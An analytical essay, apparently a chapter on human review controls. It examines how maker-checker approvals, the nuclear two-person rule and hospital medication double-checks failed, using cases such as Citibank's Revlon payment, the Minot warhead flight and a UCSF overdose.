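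But the people approving the payment did not see such a total when they released it. They checked a setting and wrongly inferred what it would do. Permission prompts for AI agents can also leave approvers to infer the consequences of an action. An enormous principal figure in the record might otherwise have alerted them, but it would have looked normal because, as part of the workaround, they had deliberately entered a repayment of the whole loan.

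The warning was weak for a similar reason. It would appear both when staff paid interest correctly and when they sent out the principal by mistake, so it couldn't help anyone tell the two apart. Staff who regularly pay interest would learn to click through it, and doing so would nearly always be correct.

Carelessness played some part, because the written instructions named all three fields, and a checker who compared the entry with them line by line would have found two unset. But a missing entry is easier to overlook than a wrong one, particularly when the field that is filled in has the most reassuring label. Software that refused to accept one wash-account field without the other two would have made the comparison unnecessary.

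The payments matched what Revlon owed its lenders to the penny. Ten investment firms, whose clients had received more than $500 million, refused to return it. Furman accepted that they had believed the money was a deliberate early repayment, and wrote that suspecting such a sophisticated bank of an unprecedented error of nearly $1 billion "would have been borderline irrational". The lenders had, in effect, relied on Citibank's checks as well. The ruling would have cost the bank about $500 million, according to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), but a federal appeals court overturned it in September 2022. Citigroup, the bank's parent, also paid a $400 million fine, which Lake (2025) attributes to the episode in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*.

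### The $81 trillion credit that a third employee noticed

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A Financial Times report, republished in The Irish Times as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), made the mistake public ten months later. It began when a check for possible sanctions violations blocked four small payments to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in the system. Technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen.

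The amount field on that screen was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, approved it for processing at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after it posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Staff reversed the credit several hours later.

As with Revlon, the harm came from a default that the maker had to change. But it is hard to explain the checker's failure to catch the error as a misunderstanding of the software. The amount was more than one and a half times the combined value of every company in the S&P 500, and nobody could believe that a client was owed that much. Either the checker didn't read the amount or the long row of digits was hard to read. It isn't clear from the public accounts which happened.

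The checker examined a form describing a payment, whereas the third employee looked at balances that the payment had already changed. An error of $81 trillion is hard to overlook in a balance, and the employee could find it without knowing about the backup screen or its zeros. Someone who checks results can therefore catch errors that the maker and checker both missed, including types of error nobody had thought to look for.

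Checking afterwards helps only if the bank can still undo the action. Citigroup could reverse the credit within hours because the money had only moved between two of its own ledger accounts. In the Revlon case, a day's delay was too long for the bank to undo the transfer.

| | Revlon payment, August 2020 | Client credit, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended amount | $7.8 million | $280 |
| Mistaken amount | about $894 million | $81 trillion |
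| People who approved or missed it beforehand | three | two |
| Time until someone noticed | about a day | 90 minutes |
| Where the money was by then | with the lenders | inside Citigroup |
| Time needed to put it right | two years of litigation | several hours |

A bank can get some of the benefit of both by delaying release and having someone check the projected balances during the delay. In the 2024 case the credit waited until the next business day, but nobody seems to have reviewed it again in that time. A fixed limit on payment size would also have worked, since no legitimate payment exceeds the bank's own assets. A spokesperson told Lake that Citigroup could not have executed a payment of that size, and that its preventative controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. If so, human approval was the weakest of the bank's protections against this error.

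The Revlon transfer was an extreme case, but Citigroup has made other large payment errors. An internal report listed ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, in which the bank processed a wrong amount but got the money back. Former regulators and risk managers told the Financial Times that near misses this large were unusual among US banks. Banks don't have to report near misses, so there is no public figure for how often a second approver catches or misses an error.

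### Makers and checkers who work together

Everyone in the two Citigroup cases was trying to do the job properly, but investigators allege that staff at Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned bank in India, used the approval system to commit fraud. The bank complained to the authorities in January 2018 that the diamond merchants Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi had colluded with its officials. The International Chamber of Commerce put the fraud at $2 billion.

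The scheme relied on letters of undertaking, in which a bank guarantees a customer's debt so that another bank, usually abroad, will lend to the customer. The guarantor normally asks the customer for security first. *K.V. Brahmaji Rao* (2025), a legal document on the case, describes eight letters, worth about $44 million, that a deputy manager, Gokulnath Shetty, and a junior colleague, Manoj Kharat, allegedly issued between February 9 and 14, 2017. The three firms that benefited had provided no security. The two men sent the instructions through SWIFT to overseas branches of Indian banks, and these lenders saw a valid guarantee. The men did not enter the letters in Punjab National Bank's own accounting system, so the bank's books showed no debt.

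A dishonest employee can get around a maker-checker rule by finding an accomplice or by using someone else's login, and the allegations include both. Kharat was the branch's single-window operator, according to The Quint's *PNB Detects Another Scam of Rs 9 Cr*, and investigators treat him and Shetty as having acted together. Shetty told investigators that he had obtained a high-level SWIFT password without authorization and shared it with others, including directors of Modi's companies, according to the Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018). If that is true, Modi's companies could authorize their own guarantees. Neither SWIFT nor the banks that lent the money could distinguish an approval made with a shared password from a genuine one.

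ICC reported that Shetty admitted issuing the first letters to Modi in 2010 and many more afterwards, but denied profiting from them. A checker may collude out of loyalty, fear or habit without sharing the proceeds, and a bank that looks only for unexplained wealth among its staff will miss this.

Other controls might have exposed the scheme earlier. According to The Quint, Shetty spent seven years at the same branch, although the bank should have moved him at least twice under its own rules. A successor would have received requests to renew guarantees that did not appear in the books. In October 2016 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, asked Punjab National Bank how it controlled SWIFT messages. Executives replied that staff sent them only after making an entry in the accounting system. Police later called this reply misleading in a charge sheet, according to Firstpost. By May 2018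 the case against Choksi alone covered 142 letters of undertaking and 58 foreign letters of credit and involved 70.8 billion rupees, according to The Hindu's *CBI files second chargesheet in PNB-Nirav Modi fraud case* (2018).

The simplest remedy was to compare the SWIFT messages with the entries in the bank's books. Any letter that appeared only in the SWIFT messages was suspect, whoever had approved it. The comparison requires no judgment about individual customers, and a computer can run it every night. It works only if the conspirators can't alter both records, which is why the FDIC asks whether a bank reconciles its wires against independent sources of information.

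### Experiments on dishonesty in pairs

The usual argument for maker-checker is that a dishonest employee will rarely find a dishonest partner. Suppose 1 employee in 100 would take part in a fraud. If willingness is independent and the bank pairs people at random, both members of a pair are willing in only 1 case in 10,000. But if the maker can choose among ten possible checkers, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is willing. The risk then rises to about 1 in 1,000, as long as the maker can tell which colleague to ask. The danger of asking the wrong one probably deters more fraud than the shortage of accomplices does.

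Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, tested how readily strangers cheat together without asking each other. One participant rolled a die in private and reported the number. The other saw that report, then rolled a die in private and reported a number too. If the reports matched, each player received that number in euros, so two sixes paid €6 each. Each pair played 20 rounds. Pairs reported matches in 81.5% of rounds, compared with the 16.7% expected from honest reporting.

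People who rolled and reported both numbers alone also cheated, but less, reporting matches in about 55% of rounds. When a player's lies benefited only the other person, matches were reported in about 42% of rounds. The two players never discussed cheating, but a player who repeatedly reports six is in effect offering to cheat together. The partner can accept by reporting six too, and either can deny that there was an offer. Similarly, a maker can submit a slightly irregular payment to see whether the checker objects, and call it a mistake if the checker does.

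The second player sees the first player's figure before confirming it, as a checker does with a maker's entry, but the incentives in a bank are different, or at least should be. Weisel and Shalvi found less blatant lying when the two players no longer gained equally from a match, and it made little difference which player's payment was changed. A bank that gives makers and checkers the same bonus based on how many payments they complete recreates the condition in which the pairs lied most.

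Bribery experiments are closer to what banks fear. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes Principle to the Lab* (2011), Schickora used a standard laboratory bribery game to compare officials who decided alone with those who had to decide in pairs. Requiring two people increased corrupt choices. The messages between partners suggest this happened because arguments about profit outweighed concern for the people the bribe would hurt. An official who feels uneasy alone may feel less so after a colleague argues for taking the money.

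These results don't mean that banks would be safer with one approver, because participants in the die game could not be caught and their lies cost only the researchers money. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib et al., 2021), which combined results from 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people, found that groups lied less when their lies harmed a third party. Bank fraud has victims and can lead to prison, so bank employees are probably harder to recruit into it than the die game suggests. But the same analysis found that people lied more when their partners did, and that lying increased as a task went on, which is a reason to worry about a maker and a checker who have worked together for years.

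Software can make collusion harder by assigning each payment to a checker at random, so the maker does not know who will check it. In the example above, this would bring the risk back toward 1 in 10,000. A randomly chosen checker may know little about the customer, though, so a bank might reserve random assignment for large or unusual payments.

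## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons and the 2007 Minot flight

A bank that assigns checkers at random makes it harder for a dishonest maker to find an accomplice, but the maker still prepares the payment alone. Under the two-person rule, nuclear forces let nobody be alone with a weapon, so a second person can step in while the first is still working.

### Where the rule came from

In the 1940s the US military kept the non-nuclear parts of the country's atomic bombs and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the nuclear cores, so neither had a complete weapon. *The President and the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2016) describes how this arrangement broke down. New weapons had the core sealed inside, officials feared a surprise Soviet attack, and by the end of Eisenhower's presidency the military held 90% of the weapons. Ordinary military units now had complete bombs, and one person in such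 a unit might do a great deal of harm.

*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a memorandum for the RAND think tank, proposed locks on nuclear weapons and more sensors to prevent detonation outside authorized use. Iklé later recalled, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that US nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon. The memorandum therefore also recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls.

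The Kennedy administration later required electronic locks, called permissive action links, which prevent anyone without a code from using the weapon. But these locks don't stop someone who has the code, or a technician who damages a weapon without trying to fire it, so a second person is still needed in those cases.

### What the Air Force requires of the two people

The US Air Force calls its version the two-person concept and sets out the rules in Chapter 5 of *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), amended in 2022. "Surety" is the military's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. A supplement for forces in Europe, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023), was revised in March 2024 and still built on the 2020 edition.

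A team consists of at least two people whom the commander has authorized. Each must be certified under a program that screens people for reliability, complete surety training, and be assigned to the task. Each must also know the task's surety requirements and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Anyone who sees such an act must take immediate steps to stop it and then report it.

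The Air Force's rule is much more demanding than NIST's dual-authorization control because it requires a second person who would recognize a mistake. That is hard to meet in other fields, including the review of code written by AI.

The rule also defines violations strictly. Anyone who finds that a lone individual has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon must report it, even if that individual touched nothing. A supervisor can therefore establish a breach from where people were standing, without finding out what they were thinking, whereas an approval log doesn't provide that kind of evidence.

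The Air Force allows some exceptions to the two-person rule. Team members may briefly lose sight of each other if constant observation is unsafe or physically impossible. If more than two people are present, one may go to a lavatory inside the protected area, as long as it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where that person is. The team may also deviate from the rule in an emergency that threatens people or the weapon, but a war exercise doesn't count as an emergency.

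Other provisions prevent a team from formally meeting the rule without providing the intended safeguard. Two people with interim certification cannot form a team. A guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the second person for somebody inside. An unqualified visitor, such as an electrician, may enter only for a specific task and must be escorted by a two-person team.

The stated aim of the two-person concept has become more modest. The U.S. Air Force's earlier instruction, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), described the concept as a way to make sure that a lone individual "cannot" perform an incorrect act. The current version aims only to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. That seems more realistic, since one of the two people may not be paying attention.

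### Locks, seals and keys

Besides having people watch each other, the Air Force uses signs, locks and detectors. It posts signs at the internal entrances to no-lone zones, where nobody may be alone, but not outside, where they would show an intruder which building to attack. One way to store a certified critical component, such as a device that handles launch codes, without a team beside it is in a vault inside a no-lone zone. Every entrance then has two padlocks that no single person can open, or one lock that needs two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors report independently to a remote station that is always staffed.

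The Air Force also divides control during maintenance at a missile launch control center. Once crews have removed the critical components, one qualified person may watch the door alone, provided it has two combination locks. In one version of the procedure, that person knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also closes the door with a numbered wire seal and reads the number to someone off site when attaching the seal and again when breaking it. The team gets its seals daily and may not keep spares at the site, so nobody can cut a seal and secretly replace it with a spare whose number they have already reported.

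A seal shows that someone has opened a door or moved a switch, but it doesn't stop them. The 2013 instruction added a separation of duties by barring the people who stored and accounted for the seals from installing them.

The best-known example of the two-person rule is the pair of launch keys for the Minuteman missile. The National Park Service's *Missileers*, a history of the crews at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, describes the procedure. Two officers worked in each underground control center. At the start of a shift, each put a personal padlock on the metal box that held the keys. If a launch order arrived, both had to agree that it was authentic before they opened the box. They then had to turn their keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch also required a matching signal from another control center, whose crew had to go through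 the same steps.

The distance between the switches prevented a rogue officer from launching a missile alone, even while the other officer slept. Shifts lasted 24 hours or more, and one officer could rest in a sleeping compartment while the other stayed at the console. The two-person rule protects less well against a technician who connects the wrong cable, because the second person has to be watching and know which cable is correct.

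### The decision that needs no second person

These rules cover how people handle weapons and carry out orders, but not the decision to use the weapons, which belongs to the president alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The armed forces have to obey an order only if it is legal, but the research service thinks doubts about legality would be more likely to lead to consultation and a revised order than to a refusal.

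The two officers underground therefore check whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise. In 1973 the Air Force dismissed Major Harold Hering, who had asked how a missile officer could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Wellerstein argues that the question was intolerable because deterrence depends on enemies believing that crews will obey.

The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* dates the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons to 1948, when the National Security Council left the decision to the chief executive. Wellerstein traces the idea to a struggle over whether generals or elected civilians should control the bomb. Speed later became the usual justification. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, which might leave the president less than ten to decide. If two people had to agree, one might be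 out of reach, or they might disagree, and an enemy might hope for either.

That is a serious argument when missiles are on their way, but it is much weaker when the United States would be striking first, since the president would usually have time to find a second person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on striking first, including the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025.

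### Six warheads on the wrong aircraft

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without anyone on board knowing. *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reconstructs how this happened.

The Air Force was removing the warheads from cruise missiles at Minot, then moving the missiles to Barksdale. Some traveled on bombers, which carried six under each wing on a frame called a pylon. The plan for August 30 named two pylons. Staff of Minot's munitions squadron then replaced one of them with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' internal daily work documents. As a result, the pylon dropped from the plan still had its warheads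 and was still on the crews' list of pylons to collect.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) describes the paperwork differently. In its account, the squadron noted the swap on informal slides but didn't change the official weekly schedule. In both accounts, two records of the same job differed and nobody compared them.

Four groups at Minot should still have found the warheads. A missile looks the same from outside with or without a warhead, but anyone can see the payload by shining a flashlight through a small window in the missile.

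- The breakout crew, which opened the storage building on August 29, had to verify the status of every weapon inside before any other work began. They did not do this properly.
- The convoy crew had to verify the payloads before towing the pylons away. An airman checked one pylon, saw nobody inspecting the other, and asked a colleague beside it whether it was "good to go". The colleague replied that it was.
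- The crew chief had to verify the payloads again before accepting them at the aircraft, and did not.
- The bomber's crew had to check every missile before takeoff. The radar navigator looked at a single missile on the right pylon, which was the one without warheads.

Staff at Minot's munitions control center also skipped a required database check on the missiles while the convoy was on its way. The check would have shown that one pylon wasn't ready to travel.

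The loaded bomber stood at Minot overnight, took off at 8:40 the next morning and landed at Barksdale before noon. It then stood there for about nine hours without a special guard. That evening a Barksdale crew came to unload it, shone a flashlight through the windows as the procedure required, and found the warheads. Air Force investigators concluded that the bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles.

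The crew at Barksdale, like the people at Minot, believed the missiles were harmless, but they looked anyway. Their check worked because they did it regardless of what they expected to find. The shared belief gave people at Minot little reason to look, but it doesn't fully explain the failures there.

The navigator told investigators that the training had covered only a spot check. Because all six missiles on the left pylon had warheads, checking one missile on each pylon would have found them, whereas checking one missile on only one pylon gave an even chance of finding them. Some of the navigator's squadron agreed that spot checks had become normal, but said that a proper one included both pylons.

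### How the checks had decayed

The crews had been taking these shortcuts before August 29. The first verification should take about 45 minutes, during which the convoy crew has nothing to do. Over the years, convoy crews had begun connecting the trailer during the verification to save time, and they did so again that morning. Once the trailer is attached, the convoy crew is ready to leave and must wait for any unfinished check.

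The markings on inert missiles had also been reduced. The Air Force stored live and inert missiles in the same building, so crews had to mark the inert ones clearly. They had once put placards on several sides of the pylon and orange cones around it, but by 2007 crews at Minot used a sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. The Defense Science Board found no written directive that specified the markings, so nobody who reduced them was breaking a clear rule.

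The pylon with the warheads had no such sheet. Its absence should have been a warning, but it was easy to overlook, like the two unset fields in the Citibank case. A marking on the live missiles would be easier to notice, though it would also help a thief identify them.

The most important loss was probably the signed transfer of custody. Each group handing over a weapon once checked and recorded its serial number, then signed a formal document with the group receiving it. The Air Force dropped this for bomber weapons but kept it for intercontinental missile warheads. The reason given was that missile warheads regularly leave the base, while bomber weapons move only within it, for exercises. That made sense until bombers began to ferry cruise missiles between bases.

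A signature can be a formality, as it often is in banks. Copying a serial number is harder to do without looking at the weapon, and it gives the next person a number to compare with the current movement plan. A crew that made this comparison would have found that it had the wrong pylon.

The wording of the checklists was also a problem. They told the breakout crew and the aircrew to "verify which payload is installed". The board talked to other crews and found that some did not take "verify" to mean a physical check. Someone who reads the word that way can honestly complete the checklist by consulting a schedule, which was wrong in this case. An instruction to shine a light through each window and write down the word stenciled inside would have left less room for interpretation.

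Inspectors from outside the squadron had missed all this. Their readiness inspections required only a limited demonstration, sometimes the preparation of a single aircraft. Nobody above the wing, the unit that runs the base, had properly reviewed the changes in procedure. The board also found that the Pentagon had received credible warnings for at least a decade that attention to nuclear work was declining, and had done little about them.

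The Air Force dismissed several commanders. In June 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked for the resignations of the service's civilian and military heads, citing both the Minot flight and a mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan.

The board recommended restoring the signed transfers, storing live and inert missiles in separate buildings, widening the inspections and making the wing commander approve every movement outside the storage area. Using separate buildings seems the best of these ideas, because it reduces the harm a careless crew can do. Requiring the commander's approval seems the weakest, because the crews, according to the magazine's account, were following a schedule the wing commander had already approved.

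### Why this was not mainly a two-person failure

The checks that failed at Minot were sequential, though people sometimes cite the flight as a failure of the two-person rule. Each group was supposed to verify the payload before passing the missiles to the next, much as a clerk passes a payment to a checker. The two-person rule addresses a different danger, that someone alone with a weapon will damage or misuse it. Neither the board nor the magazine describes a lone person tampering with the warheads or attributes the flight to one.

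Crews could have followed the two-person concept perfectly and still sent the warheads to Louisiana. Each airman watches for the other doing something unusual, but towing the missile was their assigned task. If both thought it was inert, neither would have had a reason to stop the other from towing it to the wrong aircraft. Adding a third airman with the same list would not have helped much.

The mistaken identity did weaken the two-person protection afterwards, because no-lone zones exist only around things that people know to be nuclear. While the bomber stood at Barksdale without a special guard, nobody had a reason to stop a mechanic from approaching it alone. It is not clear from the public accounts whether anyone did, but the episode shows that a two-person rule depends on people first identifying the object correctly.

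### Sagan and Bunn on adding more people

Readers of Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) would have found the flight less surprising. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards could make the sites less safe.

The first is common failure, where one cause defeats several protections at once. Each new guard, for example, might be working for the attackers. If 1 guard in 100 would help them, the chance of including a traitor is about 5% in a force of five and about 18% in a force of 20. At Minot the common cause was an innocent habit of not looking, which several groups shared.

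Sagan's second reason is shirking, the social loafing that psychologists have measured in laboratory studies. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take more risks. A site manager with a larger guard force might agree to store more dangerous material and use up the added safety. The overlapping work at Minot could be a case of overcompensation if crews hurried the first check because they knew others would follow, though the board mentions only the wish to save time.

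Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance and added other reasons for concern. A site that expands in a hurry may overwork its existing guards, or hire new ones with less training and weaker background checks. But Bunn replied that these problems don't prove that extra guards add nothing, which Sagan had not claimed. Whether extra guards help depends on how strong the effects are, and there were no public data on that.

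Bunn showed how much the answer depends on the assumptions by changing one of them. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. With six guards, nobody does anything. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each guard added. The formula for two independent checkers extends to n guards as 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is each guard's effectiveness, and gives these results:

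| Number of guards | Subtract 15 points per added guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version makes a third guard slightly harmful and a sixth disastrous. In the middle version, the force performs best with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that a sixth guard makes everyone stop working. That seems right for guards, though experienced managers can misjudge this, as Minot's did.

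Extra people can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. A larger force also has enough people to use a two-person rule for critical jobs, which a very small one does not (Russia's nuclear guards use three people, according to Bunn). A larger force is more likely to include a traitor, but it is also more likely to survive having one. Against three attackers, one traitor could decide the fight if there were five guards, but probably not if there were 20.

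*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later tested Sagan's three reasons in a computer simulation and found support for two. Common failure could make added guards counterproductive, and shirking made them inefficient. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it made the simulated system more vulnerable to a common failure. A simulation can show that these effects are possible, but not how large they are at a real site.

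Bunn's arguments apply only partly to a chain of checks like the one at Minot. Guards fight together, so each can make the others braver, but a crew chief who knows that a navigator will look later gains nothing from it and may look less carefully. Still, an additional check did help, because the crew at Barksdale found the warheads after at least four other groups that should have looked had missed them.

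Bunn proposed settling the question for guards with data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage, in which both sides carry equipment like that used in laser tag. Researchers could compare forces of different sizes and see where the benefit of adding guards levels off. But guards know when an exercise is taking place, so they are unlikely to shirk during it.

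## Pharmacist verification and bedside double-checks of medicines

In hospitals, a pharmacist reviews what the doctor has ordered, and at the bedside a second nurse may check what the first is about to give. Staff check thousands of doses a day and make enough mistakes for researchers to count them. There is little direct evidence of how well nuclear guards would respond to a real attack, because they may never face one.

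### From the doctor's order to the patient

In most modern hospitals a doctor enters drug orders into a computer, acting as the maker, and a pharmacist is the checker. *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor* (2015) by Robert Wachter, a senior physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a rule there that no order may go straight from the doctor to the nurse who will give the drug. Teaching hospitals generally want a pharmacist to approve each order in advance because many of their patients take several drugs that can interact.

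The doctor has examined the patient and knows what the treatment is for, but the pharmacist usually knows more about the drugs, including which doses are safe at a given weight, which strengths exist, and how a new drug will interact with one that another doctor prescribed. So a pharmacist can find a serious error without questioning the doctor's diagnosis. In a bank, by contrast, the checker often knows less about a payment than the maker does.

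Pharmacy Times' *Prescribing and Dispensing Errors with Oral Solutions* describes a baby whose parents told hospital staff that they gave 800 mg of levetiracetam, a seizure drug, every 12 hours. The clinician who took the history accepted the figure. A resident physician then ordered the same dose despite knowing the baby's age and weight, and the ordering software gave no warning. The hospital pharmacist saw that the dose was excessive for the baby's age and weight. This was close to an independent check, because the pharmacist judged the dose from those details and did not rely on the parents' figure.

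Ordering software also checks each order against stored rules on doses, allergies and interactions, and shows an alert if the order breaks one. In 2007 the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a state bulletin, reported a test of 30 hospital systems using 18 deliberately unsafe orders. The average system detected eight, the best 17 and the worst one. Only 40% of the systems flagged an order to inject vincristine, a cancer drug, into the spinal canal, where it is usually fatal. The software may have improved since then, but the test is a good reason not to treat the absence of an alert as proof that an order is safe.

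Once the pharmacist approves an order, a label prints and a technician or robot collects the drug. On the ward, the nurse scans bar codes on the package and the patient's wristband. PSNet's *The Role of Bar Coding and Smart Pumps in Safety*, on a US government patient-safety site, explains that the scan links the dose to the electronic order. The scan can therefore catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but not a wrong order, because the computer checks the dose against that order.

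### Orders that skip the pharmacist

Many wards keep drugs in automated dispensing cabinets. Because some patients can't wait for a pharmacist to review the order, staff can override the cabinet's usual restrictions and take a drug before the review. Guidance reproduced by Patient Safety Solutions, a consultancy, would limit overrides to emergencies and to cases where one qualified practitioner orders, prepares and gives the drug. The second exception removes the separation of duties. That makes sense for an anesthetist who is continuously watching the patient's response, but less so for a busy doctor who will leave the room. The guidance also suggests an independent double-check when someone uses an override to take a high-risk drug.

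A later issue of the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory covered 583 reports of medication errors involving overrides in 2013 and 2014. Of these, 449 involved dispensing cabinets, and about a quarter of the 583 involved a drug with a high risk of serious harm. These counts don't show how often overrides lead to errors, because overrides that don't lead to errors aren't reported.

PSNet's *Looking for Meds in All the Wrong Places* describes a death in an emergency department. A nurse misread an order for phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, as 8,000 mg, ten times the correct dose. The nurse took 32 vials from three dispensing machines and needed two bags to hold the drug. The patient died several minutes after the infusion. Several doctors and a pharmacist had been within 100 feet, but the nurse didn't ask anyone to check the calculation. Colleagues who came to resuscitate the patient noticed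 the dozens of vials, a sign of the error that anyone could have seen without knowing the right dose.

### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare condition that causes repeated infections came to UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He was supposed to take one pill of the antibiotic Septra but received 38½. Wachter investigated the case for *The Digital Doctor*, and the resident, the pharmacist and the nurse all agreed to be interviewed.

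The error began with a unit. Doses for children often depend on body weight, so the software accepted an order either in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram. As Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the pharmacist asked the resident to change the original order so that the dose would be 160 mg, which is one pill. The software defaulted to the unit last used, and the original order had been in milligrams per kilogram. The resident typed 160, meaning the total dose, and the software recorded 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed. The number of pills therefore equaled his weight in kilograms, which must have been about 38.5:

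160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38.5 pills of 160 mg

Like a bank's checker, the pharmacist had returned the faulty order instead of correcting it, which may have weakened the second review. The pharmacist had asked for 160, and the new order contained 160. Someone looking for a correction they just requested can easily see the right number and not notice that the unit is wrong.

The software detected the overdose and showed the resident an alert, which the resident closed. Colleagues had advised the resident to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019). The pharmacist closed a second alert and approved the order. The hospital's own analysis, summarized in KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), found that the small pharmacy upstairs was too busy and prone to distractions, and that the ordering program was overly complex.

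A robot then dispensed the pills. Zablocki (2016) writes in *Understand How Digital Medicine Is Changing Health Care* that staff assumed it was far more accurate than a person. In a narrow sense they were right, because it dispensed exactly what the pharmacist had approved. Wachter describes in *The Robot* how, when the same pharmacy filled orders by hand, a technician poured pills from bottles or tore them from blister packs. A technician who had to tear off 38 pills and cut another in half would have had plenty of time to question the order.

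The nurse who received them had worked at UCSF for about ten months and was covering an unfamiliar unit that night. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the nurse thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, the nurse scanned the first pill, and the computer confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. The nurse thought the boy might be in a research program. The boy swallowed them all. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he had no particular reason to object.

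About six hours later the boy had a seizure and stopped breathing. An emergency team revived him, and he spent several days in intensive care but had no lasting effects.

### Four confirmations of one number

At the bedside, the dose seemed to have passed four checks. A resident had ordered it, a pharmacist had approved it, a robot had dispensed it and a scan had matched it to the order. But the robot and the scanner checked that the pills matched the order, not whether the dose was sensible. Only the resident and the pharmacist had judged the dose itself, and both had dismissed a warning about it.

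Lerner writes in *The Robot Will See You Now* that the nurse wrongly believed the bar-code system absolutely prevented improper doses. This overreliance on the scan is automation bias, but it came from a reasonable misunderstanding of what the system compared. A screen that read "matches the order" would be less misleading than one that confirmed the dose.

The nurse also had the best evidence that something was wrong, because nobody else had seen the half cup of pills, and manufacturers generally make pills in sizes that let a patient take one or two at a time. The nurse noticed the quantity, so inattention doesn't explain the overdose. Asking the head nurse meant interrupting a busy colleague and perhaps looking foolish, while scanning a pill took seconds. The scanner probably made the overdose more likely in this case, since without it the nurse would have had to ask someone or remain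 unsure.

Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology because "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are". That trust is usually justified. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he says that patients are far safer with computers, partly because nobody has to decipher handwriting any more. His complaint is about design. Boeing's engineers watched pilots use a new cockpit for thousands of hours before releasing it. A hospital that watched residents re-enter a few dozen orders would have had a good chance of discovering the problem with the units.

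### Why people dismiss alerts

Wachter reports in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts in one month and its pharmacists received 160,000, or more than 5,000 a day. If the pharmacists spent 20 seconds on each alert, they would need nearly 900 hours a month, the working time of five or six full-time staff.

But these alert counts don't show how many alerts the pharmacists overrode. The best-known override figures are for doctors, who dismiss up to 95% of alerts, according to PSNet's *Finding Fault With the Default Alert*. That rate may not apply to pharmacists, who see a different mix of alerts and check orders as a large part of their job.

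Careful clinicians can have a high override rate because most alerts have no clinical importance. PSNet's article on alert fatigue says that clinicians should ignore those alerts. If one alert in 100 matters, someone who dismisses every alert is right 99 times out of 100. Hospitals would learn more from the share of important alerts that staff dismiss, but measuring that means going back to judge which alerts were important.

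Several patients died after a pharmacist dismissed an alert or failed to act on it. CRICO's *10-fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient whose medication list gave a dose of digoxin, a heart drug, without a unit. By the time the patient reached a rehabilitation facility, the dose had become ten times too large. The resident there correctly converted the wrong figure from milligrams to micrograms. The pharmacist received a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum and overrode it without calling the doctor, which hospital policy required. A nurse then copied the dose into the administration record.

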